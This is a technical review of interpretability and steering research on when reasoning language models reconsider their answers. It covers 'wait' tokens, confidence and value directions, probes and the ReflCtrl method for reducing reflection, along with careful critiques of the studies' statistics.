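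It's also unclear whether the direction represents reflection or just length, since it comes from prompts that ask for more or less detail. Steering along it lengthened or shortened the models' reasoning almost linearly. Steering comparable groups of other layers worked less well, and adding neighbouring layers or steering very strongly increased the risk of broken text. A direction for "write more" could produce all of these results if longer reasoning gives a model more chances to write "Wait", though this leaves open why the word becomes more likely at a given point.

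### Latents that raise or lower "wait"

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, started from the word and worked backwards. They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents on the activations after layer 15 of a distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters and its base model. For each latent, they wanted to know how much the probability of "wait" would change if they set the latent to zero just before the word:

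contribution = P("wait") − P("wait" with the latent set to zero)

A latent with a positive contribution promotes "wait", and one with a negative contribution suppresses it. Measuring the contributions exactly would have required a separate run for each latent on every text, so they estimated each one by multiplying the latent's current value by the rate at which the probability of "wait" changes along the latent's direction. If the value is 3 and the probability rises by 0.02 per unit, the estimated contribution is 0.06, or 6 percentage points. They averaged these estimates over 620 texts cut off just before the first "wait" and kept the 50 strongest promoters and the 50 strongest suppressors.

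The promoters were mostly active on words like "wait" and "But" in passages where the model backtracked or checked itself. The suppressors were more varied. Some were active when the model returned to an earlier step or expressed uncertainty, one at the full stop that ends the reasoning, and another at the final answer to a maths problem.

The researchers then strengthened and weakened each of the 100 latents while the model looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. Strengthening a promoter often produced nothing but "wait wait wait", and weakening one made the word disappear. Troitskii and colleagues suspect that these latents only help produce the word, and doubt that they trigger any particular kind of reasoning. But on average, strengthening promoters slightly delayed the first "wait", which the researchers attribute to steering too hard.

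The paper's clearest examples of changed reasoning come from four latents, three of which are suppressors. Depending on the latent, the model went back to its initial approach, repeated that it didn't know, or began recalling unrelated news. Strengthening one latent made the model reach a conclusion, while weakening it led the model to look for another possibility. These examples all come from one problem, so they show that the latents can have these effects, but not how reliably.

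A larger test used 100 competition math problems where the model had written "wait" in its original solution. The researchers strengthened the same four latents, one at a time, during only the first 100 tokens, because steering the whole response had made the text worse.

| Latent | Estimated effect on "wait" | Right answers | Median change in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 81% | None |
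| 188 | Suppresses | 84% | +28% |
| 744 | Suppresses | 81% | +39% |
| 25929 | Suppresses | 79% | +21% |
| 31748 | Promotes | 61% | +45% |

Strengthening the three suppressors made the answers longer, even though these latents make "wait" less likely at the moments the researchers examined. The probability of the word and the length of the reasoning can therefore move in opposite directions. With only 100 problems, the small differences in accuracy could be chance, but the fall to 61% is hard to attribute to chance. Comparing these results with equally strong pushes in random directions would show how much of the lengthening is specific to these latents.

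### Switching answers without writing a word

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) ran a different test on Huginn-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that can do its extra computation in its activations instead of writing a chain of thought. Two layers process the question, a block of four layers then runs repeatedly on its own output, and two final layers turn the result into probabilities for the next token.

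The researchers ran the repeated block 30 times per question and passed the result of every run through the final layers. Huginn's training varied the number of repetitions, so the final layers learned to decode the result of any run into the answer the model would give if it stopped there.

They wrote 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each and tested every question with 25 orderings of the options. One question asks how to classify starfish. The probabilities of the four options start out roughly even, then "fish" becomes the most likely, and finally the model switches to "echinoderm", the correct answer.

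Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking when one answer led for at least three consecutive steps and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases in the base variant, where all the wrong options were plausible. In 72% of these switches, the abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. It was the second closest in 22% and the least similar in 6%. The 72% is far above chance, which Cui and Ye put at 25%, though a third is a fairer baseline because there were only three wrong options.

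The new answer was right in 52% of the switches, and in the rest the model moved to another wrong answer. The three figures for abandoned answers add up to 100%, so either the model never gave up a right answer or the count excludes those cases. If it never did, it did much better than most models do when someone asks them to revise.

Cui and Ye also report that accuracy was 34% higher when the model backtracked than when it didn't, and conclude that the model is more accurate because it revises. This comparison alone can't show that, since the two groups may contain different questions. A more direct test would compare the model's accuracy on the same questions before and after it switches.

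For the same questions, the probabilities kept changing for 54% more steps when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated. When no option was right, the probabilities stayed spread out for all 30 steps. These results suggest that the extra computation responds to the problem and doesn't just follow a fixed routine.

Cui and Ye read Huginn's intermediate states but didn't alter them to see whether the final answer changed. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) describes such a test in other models that reason without words. The researchers paired problems about following connections from one point to another, with the connections changed so that the two problems had different answers. They replaced the model's internal state at one step with the state from the partner problem and let the model continue. If it then gave the partner problem's answer, the replacement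 state had changed the result. The evidence for an ongoing search was strong in only one of the three designs they tested. Huginn might not pass the same test, but running it could settle whether Huginn's intermediate preferences affect its final answer.

### What marker words leave out

Counting the word "Wait" would miss the switches in Huginn, which doesn't write out its reasoning. Models that do write it out can also re-examine it without using the word, and they can write "Wait" when they haven't found anything wrong.

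In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) measured how closely "wait" tracks errors by giving models partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic mistake. After reinforcement learning, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" within two sentences in 73.7% of cases with a mistake and 25.4% of cases without one. Before that training, the figures were 47.1% and 19.9%. The word is evidence of an error in this model, but training also made it more common after correct steps.

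The absence of "wait" is weaker evidence than its presence. Kou and colleagues examined 18 models trained with reinforcement learning from base models that hardly used the word. The median gain in accuracy on mathematics problems was 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 models still almost never wrote "wait". Another model, trained on written reasoning, opened sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Counting "wait" across such models would therefore partly measure their vocabulary.

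Huginn's results add a way to measure reconsideration without relying on vocabulary, by checking whether one answer leads for several steps before another replaces it. But this measure can't detect reflection that leaves an answer unchanged, which makes up much of what reasoning models write. It also comes from one small model answering multiple-choice questions, and ordinary reasoning models may not work the same way.

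### Does the internal change come before the word?

If an internal change causes a model to write "Wait", the change should come before the word. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for such a change in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 120 billion. They trained probes to predict each model's final answer from its activations up to a given point in the response. They also had another language model label the steps where the model being studied backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. When DeepSeek-R1 answered general-knowledge questions, these steps were about half as frequent in responses where the probe's confidence stayed high throughout as in other responses.

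The order of events was less clear. On those questions, DeepSeek-R1 reconsidered twice as often in the ten steps after a large shift in the probe's prediction as in stretches without one. This pattern did not hold on harder science questions. In GPT-OSS, the written reconsiderations seemed to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially when Boppana and colleagues changed the window or the threshold for a large shift. The probe helps predict which responses will contain reconsideration, but it does not reliably predict when it will happen.

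Even if the probe's confidence consistently fell before "Wait", that wouldn't prove the fall caused it, because a contradiction in the text could separately lower confidence and make "Wait" more likely. Interventions can distinguish these possibilities, and Cheng and colleagues found that steering along a confidence direction changes the probability of backtracking. But steering can push activations to values they rarely reach on their own, so it shows that a state can produce "Wait", not that it usually does. Troitskii and colleagues' ablation estimates are closer to the model's normal behaviour because they ablated latents that were already active before the word.

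### What the logit lens can miss

The logit lens shows only information that resembles a preference for particular words. In Du and colleagues' experiments, the activations for detailed and concise prompts already differed clearly at layer 8 of the DeepSeek model, but the words "detailed" and "concise" stood out most at layers 13 to 15. So for several layers, the activations contained information about the request that the lens barely showed.

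Some states may never correspond to a clear word. Troitskii and colleagues decoded their latents with a related method, which inserts a latent into a separate run of the model and checks which word the model predicts. The promoters decoded to "Wait" and similar words, as expected. The suppressors showed no clear pattern, but three of them were among the four latents that changed the model's reasoning most visibly. A search based only on decoded words would probably have missed them.

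The lens also reads only one token's activation at a time. Boppana and colleagues found that simple probes limited to one token predicted the final answer little better than chance, while probes that combined activations from many tokens succeeded. Information about an answer can be spread across the reasoning, so the activation just before "Wait" may not contain everything that led the model to write that word.

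In models with repeated layers, the lens can suggest that the answer changed when it didn't. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) notes that Lu and colleagues (2025) found that the decoded predictions cycled as activations passed through the repeated block. A reading taken halfway through the block may differ from one taken at the end just because the layers do different jobs. Cui and Ye avoid this by reading Huginn only after complete runs of the block, through the final layers the model uses to answer.

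## Does a model's internal confidence decide whether it reconsiders?

Researchers can make a reasoning model reconsider less by pushing its activations towards confidence, and more by pushing them towards doubt. Two teams saw this pattern, though they found the directions to push in very different ways. But confidence can't be the whole explanation, because models sometimes settle on an answer when their internal confidence seems low, and sometimes keep checking when it seems high.

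### What models do after proposing an answer

After writing that Maria has 59 pencils left, the model in the pencil problem can stop or write "Wait". Cheng and colleagues collected answer proposals like this one from about 9,400 runs of their three models, on three sets of mathematics problems and two sets of multiple-choice questions. A sentence counted as a proposal only if it arrived at an answer, as "Therefore, I think the answer is X" does and "Maybe the answer is X" doesn't. Another language model picked out the proposals, and about 89% of its choices matched the researchers' labels.

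Most proposed answers repeated an earlier one. In the 84% to 89% of runs with only one distinct answer, the Olmo model proposed it 8.6 times on average, the Qwen model 6.0 times and the distilled DeepSeek model 4.7 times. The Olmo model repeated answers even on easy problems, proposing the answer 8.6 times in one-answer runs on grade-school problems and 9.7 times in those on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students.

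When a model kept reasoning after a proposal, its next word was a backtracking word such as "Wait" or "But" 52% to 62% of the time, compared with less than 2% after the last proposal in a run. Cheng and colleagues therefore used the probability of a backtracking word to estimate whether the model was about to continue. The estimate is imperfect because models often continue without such a word.

### How a rating becomes a direction

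To measure confidence, the researchers cut a run off after a proposal and added "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is". They didn't let the model pick one digit. They averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each of them:

rating = 0 × P(0) + 1 × P(1) + … + 9 × P(9)

If the model gives 50% probability to 7, 30% to 8 and 20% to 9, the rating is the weighted average, 7.7. The researchers then took the difference between the mean activations for 100 proposals rated above the median and 100 rated below it. They recorded these activations at the end of the added sentence, just before the model writes a digit, so the method doesn't use any information about whether the model later backtracked.

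A model's ratings tend to rise over a run, so the direction could simply separate late proposals from early ones. Choosing high-rated and low-rated proposals from similar positions removed 83% of the difference in position, but the direction kept 89% of its effect on backtracking. Asking the model to rate proposals from 1 to 100, or as "low", "medium" or "high", produced almost the same ranking.

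The ratings poorly predicted what the model did next. Their rank correlation with stopping was only 0.15, out of a possible 0.59, and it was practically zero in runs that ended with a wrong answer. The entropy of the proposal sentence, a measure of how uncertain the model was about its words, was not significantly related to stopping either.

### Steering towards confidence and towards doubt

The direction had much larger effects when Cheng and colleagues steered with it. The table shows changes relative to no steering. They measured the chance of a backtracking word after steering once, at the last token of a proposal. For the last two columns, they steered more weakly but continuously after proposals where the model had originally kept reasoning.

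| Model | Steering towards | Chance of a backtracking word | Further proposals | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Doubt | +36 points | +6.0 | +3,472 |
| Olmo | Confidence | −22 points | −6.2 | −1,906 |
| Qwen | Doubt | +42 points | +4.9 | +2,183 |
| Qwen | Confidence | −22 points | −2.0 | −618 |
| Distilled DeepSeek | Doubt | +40 points | +3.3 | +1,877 |
| Distilled DeepSeek | Confidence | −34 points | −4.4 | −1,446 |

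The drops in the third column look smaller partly because about half the tested proposals were final ones, where the chance was already close to zero.

One example is a word problem about a lunch that costs $155. Without steering, the distilled model wrote that it was confident in 155, then finished. When the researchers steered it towards doubt, it proposed 155, reread the problem, and then wrote "Wait, hold on, let me think again".

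With continuous steering at these strengths, accuracy changed by no more than 1.2 percentage points in any of the models. But the researchers chose the strengths partly to keep accuracy steady. When they doubled the strength of steering towards doubt in the Qwen model, its accuracy fell by 41 points and its continuations grew by almost 20,000 tokens, probably because the text broke down and ran to the length limit.

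### Why does the transfer work only one way?

Cheng and colleagues also built a commitment direction, the difference in means between final and non-final proposals. It changed the chance of a backtracking word about as much as the confidence direction did, unsurprisingly, since final proposals almost never precede such a word. But it barely changed the ratings. Going from the strongest push one way to the strongest push the other way moved them by 0.6 to 1.2 points on the 0-to-9 scale, compared with 4.3 to 6.1 for the confidence direction.

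The confidence and commitment directions have little in common. Their average cosine similarity was 0.03, where 1 means two vectors point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. Through the logit lens, the Olmo model's confidence direction maps to words like "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. Its commitment direction maps to "However" and "Therefore" at one end, and to the start of the marker that closes the reasoning at the other.

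Confidence may be one of the things that influence whether a model stops, while the commitment direction acts closer to the choice of the next word. Steering with the commitment direction would then affect stopping without changing confidence. But the failed transfer may instead be due to where the researchers steered. They took the commitment direction from activations at the end of proposals but added it at the end of the rating sentence, where it may have little effect. Adding it at the proposal and asking for a rating afterwards would help separate the two explanations.

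### Does it help to write a confident sentence?

Confident wording affected backtracking much less than steering did. The researchers took non-final proposals that the model had followed with a backtracking word and replaced them with firmer ones, such as "Therefore, my final answer is X". This raised the chance of a backtracking word by about 1 point in the Olmo and Qwen models and lowered it by 6 points in the distilled one. Steering at the last token of the original sentence lowered it by 48, 70 and 71 points respectively.

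Adding a confident sentence after the original proposal worked better than replacing it. It raised the share of runs that finished reasoning within the next 128 tokens by 16 to 44 points, more than steering did (10 to 26 points). But a neutral extra sentence, "So the answer is X", also raised that share by 6 to 24 points. In two of the three models, more than half of the effect came from just repeating the answer.

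Written doubt had a clearer effect on what the model did next. When the researchers replaced a final proposal with a hedged one such as "Perhaps the answer is X", the chance of a backtracking word rose by 30 to 33 percentage points.

### What does added confidence cost?

A model's developer can't know in advance where the answer proposals will be, so Cheng and colleagues also tried steering weakly towards confidence from the first token. Responses became 8% to 20% shorter, but the Olmo model's accuracy on AIME fell from 80.8% to 75.8%. That drop could be due to chance, since the test had only 30 problems with four attempts at each, and the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 13.3 points to a gain of 2.5. Averaged over all five sets of questions, the model lost 2.3 points, and the confidence interval for that loss excludes zero.

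The researchers suspect that early steering makes the model too sure of pivotal steps where backtracking would have helped. When they waited 5,000 tokens before steering, the Olmo model scored 79.2% on AIME and its average drop in score shrank to 0.7 points. The reduction in length also shrank, from 15.2% to 7.1%.

In an appendix, the researchers sampled four continuations each from proposals where the answer could still change. Some of these proposals were wrong, but the model had found the right answer elsewhere in that run or in another run on the same problem. Others were right, but the model had ended up with a wrong answer in some run.

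| Model | Steering towards | Wrong proposal, right final answer | Right proposal, wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Doubt | 18% | 9% |
| Olmo | No steering | 16% | 7% |
| Olmo | Confidence | 11% | 4% |
| Qwen | Doubt | 18% | 13% |
| Qwen | No steering | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen | Confidence | 15% | 12% |
| Distilled DeepSeek | Doubt | 19% | 13% |
| Distilled DeepSeek | No steering | 17% | 9% |
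| Distilled DeepSeek | Confidence | 14% | 6% |

Each row is based on only 40 to 68 proposals, so the smaller differences may not be reliable. But the pattern is consistent with added confidence making a model keep its current answer, right or wrong. The model corrects fewer mistakes but also changes fewer right answers to wrong ones. These effects partly cancel, which helps explain why overall accuracy changed so little.

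### A second direction, from a guessing game

The confidence direction depends on models' self-reports. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) avoided self-reports and looked for a direction that represents whether the model is on course to succeed. They started with a game where a player rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 of these games. In each, the player discovers the rule partway through and satisfies it on the first try from then on.

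The researchers ran the games through Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, and looked at the first paragraph after the discovery. They averaged the activations after the point where the text satisfies the rule and subtracted the average before it. If the rule calls for a dash and the player writes "The shop was shut – we went home", the words after the dash count as high value and the words before it as low value. The resulting direction also worked for 25 rules they had held back. A token from after the text satisfied the rule scored higher along this direction than a token from before it more than 95% of the time.

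However, the high-value tokens always come later in the paragraph, so this direction could partly represent position. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that it may partly reflect quirks of the game. They also report that the logit lens shows many encouraging words, such as the Chinese for "bonus points", but the two highest-ranked entries are Chinese for "other problems" and "omission".

The better evidence comes from outside the game, where Qwen3-8B answered 455 AIME questions ten times each. Of the 4,550 runs, 1,584 contained a backtracking phrase such as "Wait" or "Let me recheck". Jiang and colleagues measured how closely the activations aligned with the value direction in each stretch of 500 tokens, comparing only runs long enough to reach that stretch. Alignment was lower on average in the runs with backtracking, and it dropped sharply just before the backtracking phrase. Boppana and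 colleagues had found no such consistent timing with their probes. The timing alone doesn't prove that low value causes backtracking.

Jiang and colleagues therefore steered the model on more than 400 AIME questions. Steering towards high value reduced the share of runs with backtracking, and steering towards low value increased it. High-value steering also made the model more likely to answer "yes" when asked whether a partial solution would turn out correct. The direction does more than promote the word "yes", because the same steering made the model less likely to answer "yes" when asked whether the solution would turn out incorrect.

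But the steering also affects how much the model writes. On programming problems, low-value steering produced longer solutions with rambling comments, and high-value steering removed comments. Longer outputs could account for some of the extra backtracking, as with Du and colleagues' "detailed" direction. Cheng and colleagues' single-token experiment doesn't have this problem, because it measures only the next token.

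### Is the later reflection just for show?

If a model's activations already reveal its answer, hundreds of further words of checking might express doubt with no chance of changing that answer. Two sets of experiments with probes bear on this. In one, the probes predict whether the model's current answer is right, and in the other, they predict its final answer. Neither prediction is the same as the model's own rating of its confidence.

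Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes on six reasoning models to predict whether each intermediate answer was correct. Given one right and one wrong answer, the probes ranked the right one higher from about two-thirds to more than 90% of the time, depending on the model and the problems. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a probe could partly predict whether an answer would be right before the model had written it. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the passage leading to the answer, and peaked at 79%. But about 77% of the answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate as the probe at its best.

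Zhang and colleagues then used the probe to stop a distilled Llama model early. When they accepted the first answer that the probe rated at least 90% likely to be right, accuracy stayed at 88.6% and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. With a threshold of 85%, it wrote 24% fewer and scored 88.2%. They conclude that reasoning models contain information about whether their answers are correct but don't use it efficiently. That may be true, but a probe trained with an answer key may find patterns that the model's later layers can't use.

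On general-knowledge questions, Boppana and colleagues' probes could often predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer almost from the start. When asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe predicted the same answer with more than 90% confidence throughout. On a question about Python code, the probe first favoured the answer that fits Python 2. At the 38th step, the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed. On harder, graduate-level science questions, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved gradually as the model worked.

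In Boppana and colleagues' general-knowledge runs, backtracking and similar moves made up 2.0% of steps when the probe stayed confident throughout, and 4.5% in the other runs. These figures don't support their description of such moves as occurring almost exclusively in runs with large shifts in the probe's confidence.

*First Try Matters* classified reflections in eight reasoning models by how they affected the answer. More than 90% left it unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The models also reflected more on easier problems than on harder ones, which is the opposite of what we would expect if doubt about the answer drove most reflection.

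A check can be real even if the answer stays the same, just as someone who adds up a bill twice and gets the same total has still checked it. The check is real if the answer would have changed had it found a problem, and answers do sometimes change, as in the Python example. Stopping a model early gives a rough idea of how much the later text matters. When Boppana and colleagues ended DeepSeek-R1's general-knowledge runs once the probe reached 95% confidence, the model used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of its original accuracy. So on easy questions, most of the later text made no difference to the score, though a little of it did.

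### Do models ordinarily use their confidence?

Cheng and colleagues noticed that unsteered models sometimes stop and give an answer they are still unsure of because they have already spent a long time on the problem. They suggest that high confidence may be sufficient but not necessary for a model to commit to an answer. The "New World Order" run casts some doubt on whether it is sufficient, because the model kept going over an answer that the probe could read with high confidence. However, the probe's confidence may differ from the model's own.

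Steering can't show how much models use the confidence direction on their own, so Cheng and colleagues also measured how strongly unsteered activations pointed along it. In the Olmo and Qwen models, this measure had rank correlations of 0.49 and 0.64 with stopping, much higher than those for the models' ratings. In the distilled model the correlation was zero, although steering worked well there. In all three models, a backtracking word was less likely when activations pointed further towards confidence. The researchers point out that the Olmo and Qwen models were trained with reinforcement learning and the distilled one wasn't, but three models are too few to tell whether that explains the difference.

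The evidence that models normally use their confidence is better for a simpler decision, whether to answer a question at all. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, first without and then with an option to decline. The model's confidence in the first round, measured by the probability of its chosen answer, predicted when it would decline in the second. Ten points more confidence went with about a 12-point lower chance of declining, and confidence was roughly ten times as strong a predictor as the difficulty of the question. The model wasn't steered in this test, so the link is part of its normal behaviour, but the correlation alone doesn't show that confidence causes the model to answer or decline.

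Kumaran and colleagues then steered another model, Gemma 3 27B. It declined to answer 66.5% of questions when steered most strongly towards low confidence and 7.0% when steered most strongly towards high confidence. By their analysis, about two-thirds of this effect came from a shift in confidence from declining to answering. But they measured that shift using the model's probabilities for the options it was choosing between, which is close to measuring the choice itself. The models also answered without a chain of thought, so the results may not apply to a model deciding whether to recheck its work.

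Jiang and colleagues shifted activations along the value direction without adding a vector, by training versions of Qwen3-8B to prefer a particular word, such as "keyboard". After training, the word's activations aligned more closely with the value direction. When told to use the preferred word in names within a program, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, as under high-value steering. Because the models produced this shift themselves while processing a word, it is more plausible that they ordinarily use the direction. But the experiment measured comments in code, not reflection, and the training may have changed the models in other ways.

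Ablation could give a more direct answer. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) used it on a model they had trained on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Disabling as few as three attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, stopped the model from verifying its answers. Researchers could similarly remove the confidence direction from the activations at answer proposals and check whether the model still backtracked more after proposals that had lower confidence before the removal. If it did, the model must be getting that information from somewhere else.

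## Can reflection be reduced without making answers worse?

Several methods cut a fifth to a half of the text that reasoning models write, and strong models lose little or no accuracy on most tests researchers have used. Smaller models often lose more, and average accuracy may not show where the losses occur.

Reducing reflection would save time and computing power, since every token uses both. In the distilled Llama model with 8 billion parameters, Yan and colleagues found that reflection took up 23.2% of reasoning tokens on GSM8K and 35.9% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. Most reflections don't change the answer, so many of these tokens seem wasted. One remedy is to stop the model early. *First Try Matters* cut off the reasoning once a few plausible answers had appeared, which saved 24.5% of tokens on five sets of mathematics problems and lowered accuracy by no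 more than 2.9%. Steering instead lets the model finish by itself but makes it less likely to recheck its answer.

### Do models reflect more when they are wrong?

Answers with a lot of reflection are wrong more often. *Stop Unnecessary Reflection* (2026) counted words such as "wait" and "hmm" in two distilled Qwen models' answers to AIME problems, and accuracy fell as the count rose. Difficult problems could produce both the reflection and the errors, so this correlation doesn't show that reflection makes answers worse.

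Suppose a model gets 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones right, however much it reflects. It reflects heavily on 20 of 100 easy problems and 80 of 100 hard ones. Of the 100 answers with heavy reflection, 18 + 24 = 42 are right. Of the other 100, 72 + 6 = 78 are right. Reflection has no effect on accuracy in this example, but accuracy is 36 percentage points lower with heavy reflection because more of those problems are hard.

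Yan and colleagues found signs of this in the Llama model. On GSM8K, reflection made up 25.8% of its steps on easy questions and 37.5% on hard ones. Among questions of similar difficulty, the amount of reflection was unrelated to accuracy.

Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, controlled for difficulty more tightly by having ten models answer each question 16 times and comparing only answers to the same question. In most of the models, answers with a larger share of review were still less accurate, especially on hard mathematics problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern in mathematics. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) also found that shorter chains of thought were more accurate and usually had fewer backtracks.

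Even this comparison can't show whether review causes errors, because a model that has made more mistakes has more to recheck. Feng and colleagues found that the share of steps in abandoned attempts predicted errors better than the share of review did. When they deleted those attempts from wrong answers and let the model continue, its accuracy improved. So the failed attempts may cause some of the errors, and the review may be partly a response to them. To measure the effect of reflection itself, researchers have to change how much the model reflects and run the same questions again.

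### How ReflCtrl works

ReflCtrl, Yan and colleagues' method, changes how much a model reflects by adding steering vectors. It splits each chain of thought into steps at the blank lines and labels a step as reflection if it contains "wait", "let me check", "double-check" or "alternatively". At the first token of every step, it records what the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer add to the residual stream. Each steering vector is the difference between the mean of these additions for reflection steps and the mean for other steps, computed from answers to GSM8K questions. ReflCtrl multiplies the vectors by the steering strength and adds them in all but the first and last six layers.

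The keyword labels are rough. Another language model, used as a judge, checked 28,413 of them, and its labels matched 87.3%. But the judge counted only 17.3% of steps as the start of a reflection, so labelling every step "not reflection" would have matched 82.7%. The keywords found 59.0% of the judge's reflections, and the judge also flagged 64.8% of the steps they flagged. Still, the vectors don't seem to depend much on the labels. Vectors built from the judge's labels pointed in similar directions (average cosine similarity 0.81) and had similar effects, though accuracy was 0.8 to 1.6 points lower.

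ReflCtrl steers only at the first token of each step. The Llama model wrote about 40 steps in a GSM8K answer of about 1,600 tokens, so the method steers at roughly one token in forty. This limits the disturbance that builds up when a method steers at every token. The vectors come from the starts of steps, where the model is about to either recheck or move on, so adding them in the middle of a multiplication may do nothing useful.

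When Yan and colleagues steered the Llama model at every token, its accuracy on GSM8K fell sharply at strengths below −0.2 or above +0.3. With stepwise steering, accuracy stayed close to normal across the whole range they tested. Stepwise steering was also more accurate when the two methods produced answers of equal length, so steering less doesn't fully explain its advantage.

### How much accuracy does it cost?

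The main tests used three models: the Llama model, a distilled Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, and the non-distilled Qwen reasoning model QwQ-32B. Each cell gives accuracy and average reasoning tokens over ten runs.

| Model and test | Strength −0.96 | Strength −0.48 | No steering | Strength +0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 88.34%, 821 | 89.46%, 1,033 | 90.09%, 1,596 | 90.25%, 3,577 |
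| Qwen 14B, GSM8K | 95.07%, 748 | 95.15%, 880 | 95.15%, 1,316 | 94.84%, 3,746 |
| QwQ-32B, GSM8K | 96.36%, 1,007 | 96.50%, 1,163 | 96.50%, 1,489 | 96.44%, 2,257 |
| Llama 8B, MATH-500 | 82.14%, 2,738 | 84.46%, 3,124 | 85.98%, 4,001 | 86.90%, 6,018 |
| Qwen 14B, MATH-500 | 89.22%, 2,247 | 90.18%, 2,535 | 91.44%, 3,315 | 91.86%, 5,789 |
| QwQ-32B, MATH-500 | 92.72%, 2,993 | 92.58%, 3,253 | 93.06%, 3,786 | 93.08%, 5,029 |

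According to the paper's abstract, ReflCtrl saves up to 43.2% of reasoning tokens "while preserving accuracy". Yan and colleagues reported a maximum of 33.6% in their first version. The 43.2% figure comes from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, where accuracy fell by 0.08 percentage points. On MATH-500, the same model at the same strength lost 2.22 percentage points. Its share of wrong answers rose from 8.56% to 10.78%, or about a quarter more mistakes.

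QwQ-32B came closest to reducing reflection without losing accuracy. At the strongest setting, it wrote 32.4% less on GSM8K and 20.9% less on MATH-500, and its accuracy fell by 0.14 and 0.34 points. Larger models also seem to lose less accuracy within a single family. On GSM8K, distilled Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters lost 1.57, 0.89 and 0.08 points. But GSM8K is easy for the 14-billion-parameter model, and its loss on MATH-500 shows that a model can manage with less reflection on one test and still need it on another.

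The vectors also worked outside mathematics. Yan and colleagues tested them on three subjects from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, at strength −0.96.

| Subject | Llama 8B | Qwen 14B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional accounting | −6.4 | +0.7 | +0.8 |
| High-school computer science | −7.7 | +0.2 | −0.1 |
| Formal logic | −1.6 | −0.8 | +0.6 |

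The Llama model's losses in accounting and computer science were much larger than its losses in mathematics, although it saved a similar or smaller share of tokens in those two subjects. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the three models wrote 20% to 24% less at this strength, and none did worse.

Steering also shortened steps that weren't labelled as reflection. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote 372 fewer tokens in reflection steps and 337 fewer in other steps, so nearly half of the reduction came from the other steps. Yan and colleagues take the much larger percentage drop in reflection, 75.5% against 33.8%, as evidence that the method targets it. Some of the text removed from other steps was probably rechecking that the keywords had missed, or calculations that followed a "Wait", and some may have been ordinary reasoning.

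### Which answers does the model lose?

A model could save tokens by stopping early on hard problems, which would barely affect its score if it usually got them wrong anyway. To check for this, Yan and colleagues grouped the MATH-500 problems by how often the unsteered Llama model solved each one in ten attempts.

| Difficulty | Problems | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy at −0.96 | Tokens saved |
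|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (over 80% solved) | 399 | 98.0% | 94.8% | 33.2% |
| Medium (50% to 80%) | 41 | 60.0% | 53.2% | 26.3% |
| Hard (under 50%) | 60 | 12.5% | 12.3% | 20.0% |

About four-fifths of the correct answers lost were on easy problems, which the model had almost always solved before. Accuracy fell most on medium problems, where the model presumably has a fair chance of both making a mistake and catching it, but there were few of them. The savings didn't come mainly from hard problems either.

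The way the groups were formed probably exaggerates this pattern. With only ten attempts per problem, some problems end up in the easy group because the model got lucky. If the same attempts were also used for the "without steering" scores, a second run without steering would show slightly lower accuracy on easy problems and slightly higher accuracy on hard ones. Steering could therefore have slightly reduced accuracy on hard problems even though the measured result was flat. This bias doesn't affect the overall drop of 3.84 points on MATH-500.

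### Does uncertainty trigger the reflection?

If models reflect when they are unsure, suppressing reflection uniformly would remove some of the most useful checks along with the useless ones. Yan and colleagues argue that uncertainty is one trigger of reflection and offer two pieces of evidence.

One is entropy, the model's uncertainty about its next words. In the Llama model's GSM8K answers, entropy averaged 0.734 in steps followed by a reflection and 0.599 in steps followed by anything else. With more than 50,000 pairs of consecutive steps, the difference is unlikely to be chance. But the two groups overlap heavily. If their values follow roughly bell-shaped curves, a step before a reflection has higher entropy than a step before anything else only about 61% of the time. The comparison also doesn't hold the question fixed, so the gap could arise because harder questions raise both entropy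 and reflection. Cheng and colleagues, who looked only at sentences proposing an answer, found no significant link between entropy and stopping.

Activations along the reflection direction also partly predict whether the answer is right. Yan and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random right answer above a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The AUROC was 0.850 for the Qwen model, 0.772 for the Llama model and 0.564 for QwQ-32B, compared with 0.716, 0.736 and 0.555 for a classifier using the whole final-layer activation.

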